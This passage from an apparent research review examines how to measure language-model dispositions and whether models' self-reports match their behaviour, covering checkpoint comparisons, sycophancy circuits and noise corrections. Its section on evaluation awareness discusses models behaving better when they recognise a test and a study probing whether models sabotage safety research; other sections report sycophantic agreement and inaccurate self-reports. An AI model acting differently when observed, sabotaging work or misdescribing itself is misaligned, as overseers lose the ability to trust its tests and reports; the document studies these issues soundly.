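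Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether a model's preferences affect its actions, and found that offering a preferred outcome as the prize in a writing contest did not improve the texts. They collected 8,400 pairs of translations from Chinese, essays, grant abstracts and incident reports. The preferred outcome did not reliably produce the better text in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Its share of wins ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts, where chance would give 50%. The interval for the overall share was 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is still possible.

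Several other explanations for this result failed. A larger gap in utility between the two prizes made no difference, and the models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when no prize was stated. Letting them reason before writing their essays did not help either. The models were also not already writing as well as they could, since directly asking them for effort improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations.

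Zhou and Ackerman found one case in which the consequence of success did affect the writing. They told models that a winning text would fund a cause that developers had probably trained them to oppose. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, these texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts whose prompts named no cause. So models can write worse when a consequence is objectionable, but the ranking inferred from their choices did not predict how well they would write.

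*Value Leakage* (2026) used a different measure of effort and reports a different result. How long models persisted in an agentic task that led to a donation depended on who received the donation. Preferences may influence decisions made during a task, such as whether to continue, more easily than they influence the quality of prose, but this is a guess until someone measures persistence and quality in the same models.

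### Preferences tested in games

A fairer test of fitted preferences might still have the model make choices, but ones in which several of its preferences conflict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this with three open models. Each model took 15 choice tests, ten of them established instruments from economics and psychology. It also played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy was disclosed in the prompt. In one, the public goods game, both players receive 10 tokens per round and may contribute some. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, so the contributor loses tokens while the players' combined total grows.

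To compare tests and games, the researchers fitted the same formula to both. Leaving out a constant scale factor, the value of an outcome is

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

Here $X$ is what the model earns, $Y$ is what the partner earns and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weight $\theta_m$ is for money, $\theta_{eq}$ is for avoiding inequality and $\theta_{env}$ is for the environment. $\theta_a$ is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The researchers also fitted parameters for imperfect play, such as how consistently the model picks the better option, so that mistakes would not be counted as selfishness.

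What the model does can depend on the share $\theta_a$. Suppose only money counts and a contributed token returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. With $\theta_a = 0.5$, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15, so the model should contribute. With $\theta_a = 0$, it is worth −0.5, so the model should keep its tokens.

When the models received no instructions about what to value, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each had a $\theta_a$ of about one half in the choice tests. In all three games, it was close to zero for each model. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games. Abels and colleagues then used the parameters from the choice tests to predict moves in the last round of each game, when there are no future rounds to plan for. Every model earned more for itself than predicted in every game, so poor planning alone can't explain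 the difference between the tests and the games.

Parameters fitted in one game generally predicted choices in the other games at least as accurately as a benchmark that knew the intended preferences and played perfectly. But these models had been instructed to adopt one of 23 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and the instructions stayed the same in every game. Part of the carry-over may therefore come from the instructions, which makes the result weaker evidence about native dispositions. Even with the same instructions, the fitted parameters varied between games. Models told to value only the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in a game about preventing a collective loss and 0.423 in a game about sharing a limited resource.

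The runs without instructions are the better evidence on native dispositions. Their results are consistent with a tendency that holds across similar situations, in this case the three games, but changes in other situations. Each game had only one description, so it is unknown how much of the gap between tests and games comes from wording.

### When the model recognizes the test

A test is itself a situation, and evaluation awareness can change how a model behaves in it. A model that behaves more carefully once it recognizes a test will show a low rate of bad behavior there, whatever it does elsewhere. With $a$ for the share of conversations in which the model recognizes the test, $r_a$ for its rate of the behavior in those conversations and $r_u$ for its rate in the others, the measured rate is

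$$m = a\,r_a + (1-a)\,r_u$$

Suppose a model recognizes 60% of test conversations as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 10% of the rest. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 4.6%. If it mistakes only 5% of ordinary conversations for tests, its rate there is about 9.6%. More test samples would make the 4.6% estimate more precise but no closer to 9.6%. If the model reports a rate of 10% when asked, the report is nearly right about ordinary use but about twice the rate measured in the test.

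Researchers have good reason to think that models often recognize tests, but there is no single rate. *Stated values, revealed habits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays reports from researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that more capable models recognize tests more often. According to the post, models that recognize a test give the desired answers far more often, and the test stops predicting what they do elsewhere. Slama and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Goldowsky-Dill and others that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often knows when it is in an alignment evaluation. They list test recognition as a limitation of their own study, though they can't tell how it would affect their results.

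The rate depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic made the scenarios in its Petri tool more realistic, Claude models remarked on being tested about half as often. Counting these remarks also underestimates recognition, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Researchers can probe the network's internal activity for recognition instead, but Noël's results show how much such a probe depends on the prompts used to build it.

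A measured rate of zero can be hard to interpret. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed instance. The models may have no such tendency, or they may have recognized that the lab was staged. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also frequently refused some of the work, so they had no opportunity to sabotage it.

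A researcher can roughly estimate how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by comparing runs in which the model remarks on the test with runs in which it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because scenarios that are easier to recognize as tests may also differ in other ways. For instance, a threat that looks contrived may provoke less bad behavior even from a model that believes the threat is real.

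### Matching the question to the behavior

Psychologists had the same difficulty with people, whose stated attitudes often failed to predict what they did. In a 1977 review, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude and a behavior should correspond closely only if they match in action, target, context and time. For example, someone's attitude to taking the bus to work tomorrow is a much better guide to whether they will do it than their general concern for the environment. That general concern should be compared with a range of things they do for the environment.

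A model's self-report can likewise be compared with its behavior only at the same level of generality. The action might be abandoning a correct answer, the target a chemistry question and the context a homework chat. The closest equivalent of time is the checkpoint, since a later version of the model may behave differently. If the test consists of one-sentence objections to chemistry answers, the self-report question has to describe those objections. A question about how often the model gives way to users needs a test that covers many subjects and kinds of objection.

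Studies of the gap between what models say and what they do don't always meet this standard. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. The probability that a model followed a given principle differed between the two by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But one general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the matching scenario told the model to be Peter and choose between two women. Another was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one of its scenarios had two people die to save five. A model could answer both general questions truthfully and still choose differently in the scenarios, so an unknown part of the gap comes from the mismatch between questions and scenarios.

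Taubenfeld and colleagues use dilemmas that match the self-reports better, because each general statement can be compared with the average over a set of dilemmas. The gap they found for impulsiveness is therefore evidence against the self-reports.

A researcher who finds a mismatch can narrow the question or widen the behavior, for instance by sampling scenarios that stand in for the general case. Widening requires a decision about how much each context should count. With $w_c$ for the share of use that falls in context $c$, the general rate is

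$$y = \sum_c w_c\,y_c$$

A model that gives way to 12% of objections to homework help and 30% of objections to legal letters has an overall rate of 13.8% if nine tenths of the objections concern homework, and 21% if half do. A self-report of 14% would be accurate for the first mix and 7 points too low for the second, although the model's rate for each kind of request is the same in both. The question put to the model therefore has to specify the mix of uses, or the researcher has to ask about each context separately and weight the answers.

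## What does comparing base and post-trained checkpoints show?

The measured rate of a tendency applies only to the checkpoint tested. When developers have also released the base model, researchers can run the same test on both checkpoints to see whether the tendency existed before post-training.

Suppose a post-trained model abandons 30% of its correct answers under pushback. If the base model abandons 28%, the tendency came from pretraining. If the base model abandons 10%, post-training amplified the tendency, and if it abandons none, post-training introduced it. If the base model abandons 60%, post-training weakened the tendency.

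Sampling error makes these verdicts uncertain. With 100 independent replies from each model, a rise from 10% to 20% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true change could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. "Installed" is the hardest verdict to support because it requires showing that the base model's rate is near zero, which takes many replies.

Comparing the checkpoints also doesn't give a native disposition the target value it lacks, because nobody aimed for the base model's 10% either. If both models favor the first option listed to the same degree, that bias cancels out of the difference between them, but they may not share it. The post-trained model has to report its own behavior accurately, regardless of what the base model does.

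### When the base model can't read the prompt

A chat assistant receives each conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Models learn this layout in post-training. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. So they gave the base model plain text and compared its replies with the post-trained model's replies to chat prompts. As they acknowledge, this comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format.

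A researcher can separate the two effects by also running the post-trained model on the plain prompt. With $y$ for the measured value,

$$y_{\text{post, chat}} - y_{\text{base, plain}} = (y_{\text{post, plain}} - y_{\text{base, plain}}) + (y_{\text{post, chat}} - y_{\text{post, plain}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of post-training with the prompt held fixed, and the second is the effect of the chat format on the post-trained model.

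*Represented but misread* provides all three values for six base models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text. That is a judgment with a right answer, not a disposition, but the problem of comparing checkpoints is the same. The score is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text draws a stronger "AI" answer than a randomly chosen human text, and $z$ is the inverse of the function $\Phi$ from the Thurstonian model. A score of 0 means guessing and a score of 1 means an AUC of 76%. A negative score means that human texts drew the stronger "AI" answers.

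| Model and texts | Base, plain | Post-trained, plain | Post-trained, chat | Change from training | Change from format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, textbook summaries | 1.64 | 0.68 | 0.27 | −0.96 | −0.41 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, newspaper articles | 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.23 | −0.56 | −0.27 |
| OLMo 2 7B, textbook summaries | −0.12 | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.32 | +0.28 |

When both OLMo 2 checkpoints were given the same plain-text prompt, post-training lowered the score by 0.32. The chat format happened to restore most of that loss, so a researcher who compared the base model on plain text with the post-trained model in its chat format would see a change of only −0.04 and wrongly conclude that training had no effect.

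Measuring in plain text also has a drawback, because users never talk to the post-trained model that way. A researcher needs the value measured in plain text to learn what training changed, and the value measured in the chat format to check a self-report about conversations with users.

### When the base model doesn't answer the question

A base model may read the prompt and then continue it with something other than an answer. *Represented but misread* avoids this problem by reading the probabilities of two fixed answers. Its score for each text is

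$$dv = \log P(\text{AI}) - \log P(\text{human})$$

averaged over both orders of the options. If the model gives "AI" a probability of 30% and "human" 10%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The sum of the two probabilities shows whether the model is answering at all. The study left conditions in which that sum was below 30% out of its statistical comparisons. In a second test, on whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true, the two Gemma 3 base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on the two answer words.

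Graded scores also show differences that counts of answers miss, since in 23 of the 36 plain-prompt conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Base models could also be very sensitive to the order of the options. The OLMo 2 base model called 89% of the short chat messages AI-written under one order and none under the other. Testing only one order might have led someone to conclude that post-training had removed a strong bias, or created one.

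Another remedy is few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the test's layout before the question. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest it for their own comparison but did not run it. The examples may also teach the behavior being measured. In *Represented but misread*, 16 labeled examples reliably improved the judgments of short chat messages in 8 of 11 model conditions. In a pushback test, examples of an assistant standing firm would teach the base model to stand firm. Equal numbers of firm and yielding examples might pull its rate of standing firm towards one half. It is probably safer to take the examples from an unrelated task, so that they show only the layout, and to give the same ones to both models.

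### When the base model needs a scaffold

Agent tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are harder to match between base and post-trained models. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), base models ran with a light harness of a simple system prompt and relaxed rules for calling tools. The post-trained models performed worse with that harness, so they ran with each benchmark's standard scaffolding.

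The harness raised the average single-attempt success rate of eight base models from 5.6% to 15.6% on a tool-calling benchmark, but barely changed it on another benchmark, from 44.2% to 42.6%. So on some tasks a base model's measured rate can nearly triple without any change to the model. Giving the base and post-trained models the same harness would handicap one of them, but if each gets its best harness, the models differ in both harness and training. A careful researcher runs and reports every combination, as with the chat template.

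In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a base model as a text continuer instead of an incomplete chatbot. They drop the chat template and system prompt and write the agent's work as a structured log of thoughts, commands and results, which resembles text the model saw in pretraining. The log opens with the first few steps of a run by a post-trained model, and the base model continues from there. If it repeats itself or submits its work without changing anything, it gets one hint.

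The method lets base models complete real software tasks. The rankings of six base models under two scaffolds correlated at 0.89, but individual solve rates were less stable. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, for example, solved 22% of the tasks per attempt with one scaffold and 33% with the other. The opening steps borrowed from the post-trained model are a bigger concern when measuring dispositions. If that model began by cautiously inspecting files, a base model that also acts cautiously may only be continuing the pattern.

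### When post-training narrows the outputs

Post-training also tends to make a model's replies to the same prompt more alike. Oh and colleagues ran each task 128 times. On WebShop, an online-shopping test, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 87.6% of tasks in some runs but not others, compared with 30.0% for the post-trained version. The share of tasks solved in every run rose from 0 to 26.0%, and the share never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%.

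The same number of replies therefore gives a less precise estimate for the post-trained model than for the base model. Suppose a researcher collects 20 replies to each of 50 prompts, and differences between prompts account for 10% of the variation in the base model's replies and 70% in the post-trained model's. After adjusting for the design effect, the 1,000 replies are worth about 345 independent replies from the base model but only 70 from the post-trained one. Near a rate of 50%, the margins of error are about 5 and 12 percentage points. The researcher should choose the number of prompts based on the precision needed for the post-trained model.

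The number of attempts can reverse a comparison. Suppose a base model shows some behavior in 30% of its replies to every prompt, while the post-trained model always shows it on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest. Both average 30%. If the researcher instead counts the prompts on which the behavior appears at least once in ten replies, the base model scores 97% and the post-trained model scores 30%.

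Oh and colleagues found this kind of reversal in task success. Post-trained models generally did better on a single attempt, but with 128 attempts the Gemma base model solved over 85% of the WebShop tasks at least once, compared with 56% for its post-trained version. The base model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts. Because the two ran with different scaffolds, training may not explain the whole gap. Still, a safety test of whether a behavior ever appears can rank two checkpoints differently from a test of how often it appears.

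### A tendency that post-training amplified

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated how Llama-3.1-8B comes to agree with a user's wrong answer. They used factual multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the prompt included a wrong opinion. Then they searched for the attention heads responsible, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one.

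To test a head, they ran the model on the prompt with the opinion but replaced that head's output with its output on the prompt without the opinion. With $\Delta$ for the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the wrong one, the head's effect is

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

If the difference is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the replacement, the replacement restored 3 of the 6 points lost, so the effect is 3/6, or one half. In the post-trained model, one group of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, and another group in the later layers retrieved whichever answer the model went on to give.

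Both groups of heads, early and late, already existed in the base model. The two checkpoints shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The ten strongest late heads had almost the same average effect in each checkpoint (0.118 and 0.117). The ten early heads that were strongest in the post-trained model averaged 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model. Choosing heads for their strength in one model exaggerates the gap, because some of that strength is chance, but the effects across all the early heads were still about a third larger after post-training. This is good evidence that post-training amplified an existing mechanism.

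Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the post-trained model gives way more often, because it included only questions on which both models had switched to the wrong answer. Both prompts stated the wrong answer as a bare fact, but only the post-trained model's prompt used the chat template, so the format may explain part of the difference. The comparison also covers only prompts that name a wrong answer. When a user merely asked the post-trained model whether it was sure, only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same, and several of the others seemed to suppress the correct answer. The two kinds of giving way may therefore have developed differently during training.

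### Less like people after post-training

Other comparisons use human behavior as the yardstick. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. They gave each model the transcript up to a participant's response and noted the probability $p(y_i)$ that it assigned to the response the person actually gave. The score is the average of the negative logarithms,

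$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i)$$

and a lower score means that the model predicts people better.

Post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison. The average drop in accuracy was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they appeared in three model families and persisted across prompt formats. In the Qwen family, the drop for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though newer base models predicted people better than older ones.

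Narrowing could explain such a result. If 80% of people take a sure payment, a model that gives that choice a probability of 80% scores 0.50, and one that gives it 99% scores a worse 0.93. But both models have the same favorite answer, which matches 80% of people. If post-training only narrowed the outputs, the post-trained models' favorite answers would match people's choices at least as often as the base models' did. Binz and colleagues found that they matched less often, so post-training had also changed which answers the models preferred.

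The loss was largest in tests of reasoning and language processing. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text and that training for correct answers overwrites them. This explanation fits Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that newer OpenAI models were closer to risk neutrality, although that study included no base models. Further training doesn't always cause this loss. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people's behavior better than it had before fine-tuning, even in experiments that were not in its training data.

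These results don't show how strong any one disposition is, because a model can become less human-like by growing more cautious or more reckless. They do suggest that a model trained on text about how people behave might describe itself as behaving like them even after post-training has made it less human-like. This is a guess, because nobody in the study asked the models about themselves.

### Which stage makes the difference

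Comparing only the first and last checkpoints doesn't show when during post-training a change happened. That requires the checkpoints in between, which the developers of the OLMo and Apertus models released. *Represented but misread* tracks authorship judgments across these checkpoints. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2's score fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during supervised fine-tuning, then stayed near −0.45 through preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5's score fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning and stayed near zero afterwards. Most other cases looked similar, but OLMo 3 Instruct's score on short chat messages fell only during preference optimization.

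Across the six model families, post-training lowered the score by 0.34 on average, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.56. For a judge that starts at chance, that drop lowers the AUC from 50% to about 40%. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the human and AI texts well, so the models had the information they needed, but their answers didn't reflect it.

Prompt wording affected this result as much as it affects measured rates. Across three versions of the prompt, the score fell by 0.29 on average and declined in 39 of 54 comparisons. Only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined under all three versions. Moving the question in front of the text changed the estimated effect of training on a single combination by 0.30 on average, while the effect itself averaged 0.43 in size. The average decline across models and prompts is well supported, but one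 prompt can't establish a decline for one model. Post-training also doesn't make judgment worse in general, since it improved several models' answers on the negated statements.

### Equal checkpoints that respond differently

A base model's tendencies also depend on which data it saw and when. Qin and colleagues tested successive pretraining checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model. Its success rate on software tasks was 10% at the end of the second stage and 27% at the end of the third, when the developers first added records of agents at work. The developers also increased the length of text the model could handle at that point, so the data may not explain the whole jump. Either way, a tendency that came from pretraining may have emerged only in the last few percent of it.

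Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested the effect of this last portion directly. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens of training. They trained each copy on a further 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics or text about safety. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference optimization.

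After supervised fine-tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Lu and colleagues then measured how much refusal each copy lost in the next stage. With $R$ for the refusal rate, the loss for copy $c$ and its advantage over the web copy are

$$E(c) = R_{\text{SFT}}(c) - R_{\text{DPO}}(c), \qquad P(c) = E(\text{web}) - E(c)$$

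where SFT marks the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and DPO the one after preference optimization. The web copy lost 32.2 points and the safety copy 24.0, an advantage of 8.2 points that varied by less than a point across three training runs. On one set of unsafe prompts the losses were 51.9 and 35.7 points. The copies trained on the other four sources gained little or no protection. The safety text helped only if it came last, and the effect almost disappeared when the final portion was a tiny fraction of all the pretraining. It also appeared in a second model family.

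Two checkpoints can therefore have the same measured rate and still respond differently to the same further training. Preference optimization lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32 points, but it might not have the same effect on another model with the same starting rate. A comparison that attributes a change to one training stage shows only how that stage affected that particular base model. The models here were very small, and refusal is only one behavior, so the size of the effect in a current frontier model is unknown. Lu and colleagues also did not ask the copies about themselves. If the copies had described their refusals the same way after supervised fine-tuning, and kept those descriptions through preference optimization, at least one description would have ended up inaccurate.

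### How self-description changes between checkpoints

Comparing self-reports from a base model and its post-trained version is harder than comparing their behavior, because a base model has no settled self to describe. Chen and colleagues avoided the words "I believe" in their base-model prompts because the convention that "I" and "you" stand for the user and the model comes from post-training. If someone asks a base model how often it gives way in arguments, the most likely continuation may be a forum user's answer.

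Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the words that base and post-trained Qwen3-1.7B used when answering questions such as "what fascinates you?". The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the post-trained model's, and "understanding" in 16% and 34%. "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the post-trained model's answers, but for the base model the researchers could establish only that the figure was below 9%. The data therefore can't show whether post-training installed the philosophical vocabulary or amplified it. The researchers picked the words because the post-trained model used them often, which exaggerates the difference. They also gave the two models different prompt formats.

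Other post-trained models have different habits when they talk about themselves. Gemma-2-2B mostly points out that it is an AI and compares itself with humans, while Llama-3.1-8B talks about its capabilities and about science. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen changed how Gemma talks about itself by adding a fixed vector to its activations. The share of answers with a disclaimer about being an AI fell from 97% to 61%, and all the answers came to use "we". They didn't test whether any other behavior changed with these habits.

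The comparison is cleaner among post-trained checkpoints, since each of them can answer a question about itself. An invented example shows why one checkpoint isn't enough:

| Checkpoint | Measured rate of giving way | Reported rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| After preference optimization | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 12% | 20% | +8 points |

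The model gives the same answer at every checkpoint, and that answer is exactly right at the middle one. A researcher who tested only the middle checkpoint would conclude that the model has accurate self-knowledge.

Self-reports sometimes change with training, as they did when Vaugrante and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully and then realigned them. But that harmfulness was instilled rather than native, and steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues changed self-reports and behavior separately.

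Training can change a model's self-report by changing what the model represents about its own behavior or how it turns that representation into an answer. *Represented but misread* separates these two effects for judgments about texts. In one experiment, the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 included about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news articles alongside 20,000 ordinary conversations. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages, while what it represented about the texts changed little. If self-reports work similarly, a small number of training examples about how an assistant should describe itself could make its answers accurate for some tendencies and wrong for others.

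A researcher can test whether a model's self-reports follow its behavior by comparing two checkpoints. They measure how often a behavior occurs in many subjects at both checkpoints, ask each checkpoint to estimate its own rate in each subject, and check whether the reported rates changed where the measured ones did. This takes more data than testing a single checkpoint, because the change in a rate is less certain than the rate itself.

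## How does noise in the measured behavior limit the score of a self-report?

A self-report can be exactly right and still get a poor score, because researchers score it against measured rates, which contain errors. If a model reports its true rate of giving way in each of 50 subjects, and the measured rates are off by several points in either direction, its reports will not match the measurements perfectly. How closely they can match depends on how large the errors are compared with the differences in the true rates between subjects.

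### The limit on a correlation

With $t_i$ for the model's true rate in subject $i$ and $e_i$ for the measurement error, the measured rate is $y_i = t_i + e_i$. With $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variances of the true rates and of the errors, the reliability of the measured rates is

$$R_y = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Self-reports have a reliability too, $R_s$, since a model may answer 20% one time and 30% the next. Suppose the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. On average they then leave the covariance unchanged, which measures how far the reports and the rates rise and fall together. But they widen the spread of both lists, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

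$$r_{\text{obs}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_y R_s}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation", and Charles Spearman described it in 1904. In the pushback test with 50 chemistry questions, the measured rate of 12% had a standard error of 4.6 points. If every subject has an error of that size and the true rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the reliability is 64/(64 + 21), or 0.75. If a model reported every true rate exactly, the expected correlation between its reports and the measured rates would be √0.75, or 0.87. This is the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured behavior. With a reliability of 0.31, the ceiling is 0.56.

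*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses both the one-sided and the two-sided limit for networks that predict people's ratings of how authentic an image looks. The one-sided limit is the square root of the ratings' reliability. The two-sided limit also accounts for disagreement among retrained copies of the same network. For self-reports, the equivalent of retraining is asking the model the same question several times.

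Correlating two random halves of the measurements gives the reliability of only half the data, so researchers adjust the result with the Spearman-Brown formula, in which $k$ is the factor by which the amount of data grows:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,R_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

If the two halves correlate at 0.18, the full set has a reliability of 0.31, since it has twice as much data as each half ($k=2$). Raising that to 0.80 would take about nine times as much data of the same kind, and the ceiling on the self-report's score would rise from 0.56 to 0.89.

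### Correcting for the noise

Solving the attenuation formula for the true correlation gives a correction:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{R_yR_s}}$$

Dividing an observed correlation of 0.40 by its ceiling of 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of 0.71. The correction estimates what the correlation would be if the researcher could measure both sides without error. It adds no information, and it increases the uncertainty by the same factor as the estimate. An interval of −0.18 to 0.70 around the 0.40 becomes −0.32 to 1.25, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

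The reliability is itself an estimate, and when it is low, small errors in it change the corrected value a lot. Assuming perfectly repeatable self-reports, the same 0.40 becomes 0.57 if the reliability of the behavior is 0.50, and 1.03, an impossible correlation, if it is 0.15. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares how questionnaire scores correlate in people and in models, cuts such impossible values back to 1 or −1, but this doesn't make them trustworthy. Its results for short subscales also depended on how low a reliability the analysis allowed.

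The usual confidence intervals for corrected correlations make this worse by treating the reliabilities as known. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) showed that in small samples these intervals contain the true value less often than they should, and proposed a more cautious method. Li and Ni's procedure tests whether each reliability differs from zero and returns no corrected value if either fails the test. If both pass, it errs towards a smaller correction.

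The formula also assumes that errors in the self-reports are unrelated to errors in the behavior ratings. If the same bias affects both, it raises the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates a figure that was already too high.

### Self-reports from 25 models

The largest test of self-reports against rated behavior that allows for this noise is by Contreras. Earlier studies had mostly given models personality questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch with behavior might only have meant that human traits don't suit chatbots. Contreras wrote 300 new items about language models' habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. For 240 of them, the model rated from 1 to 5 how well a statement described its typical behavior. The other 60 were scenarios with four possible responses.

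Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation at temperature 1. Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and kept 100 statements in five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The self-report scores were very repeatable, with a correlation of at least 0.965 between the first 15 runs and the last 15 for every trait, so almost all of the noise in the comparison comes from the measurements of behavior.

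He measured behavior with the judge and human ratings of open-ended replies described earlier. The table shows how well the 25 models' self-reports matched each set of ratings. The corrected values allow for noise in both the self-reports and the human ratings.

| Trait | Reliability of human ratings | Noise ceiling | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Corrected | Self-report and judge ratings |
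|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | −0.18 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The self-reports' average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in those ratings can't explain such a low correlation, because the ceilings it sets lie between 0.55 and 0.78. The human and judge ratings also correlated with each other at 0.51 on average, so the models really did differ in ways that a good self-report could have matched.

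Verbosity is the exception, at 71% of its ceiling. When Contreras compared the models separately on each prompt, verbosity was the only trait whose self-reports reliably matched the human ratings. The correlation averaged 0.22 and was positive on 13 of 20 prompts. The evidence is still thin, because if five independent traits were all unrelated to behavior, at least one would reach a correlation of 0.40 by chance about one time in nine. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models.

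The self-reports' failure on guardedness is the most telling, because people and judge models agreed on that trait more than on any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. The correction for noise can't make a negative correlation positive, because it divides by a positive number.

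The guardedness result has two weaknesses, though. Only four of the 20 prompts invited guarded behavior. On those four, the correlation was positive, at 0.35 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62, but each model had only six to nine ratings, so this is only a hint. The questionnaire and the ratings also measured slightly different things. People judged whether the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked", while one of the 16 statements that counted towards self-reported guardedness was about caring more for accuracy than for being agreeable. A model could agree with that statement without ever holding back.

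The ceilings may be too high. Each model's human score came from about a dozen replies, most of which two or more people rated. A random split can put two ratings of the same reply into different halves, which makes the peculiarities of that reply look like stable features of the model. The ratings are therefore probably a less reliable measure of the model's general behavior than the table shows, and the highest correlation that an accurate self-report could reach is probably lower too.

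A self-report with repeatable answers can still change with the format of the questions. Contreras compared agree-or-disagree statements with scenarios meant to cover the same habits, and the two formats' rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Scoring mistakes can also distort the results. An earlier version of the analysis didn't reverse the scores for statements worded in the opposite direction, and its guardedness scores correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones. Fixing the mistake removed a positive correlation between self-reported and rated guardedness.

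### Agreement with judge models

On responsiveness, noise explains part of the gap between the judges' figure (0.53) and the human figure (0.18). People rated only 300 of the 2,500 replies, so their averages are less precise. But correcting for this noise raises the human figure only to 0.26.

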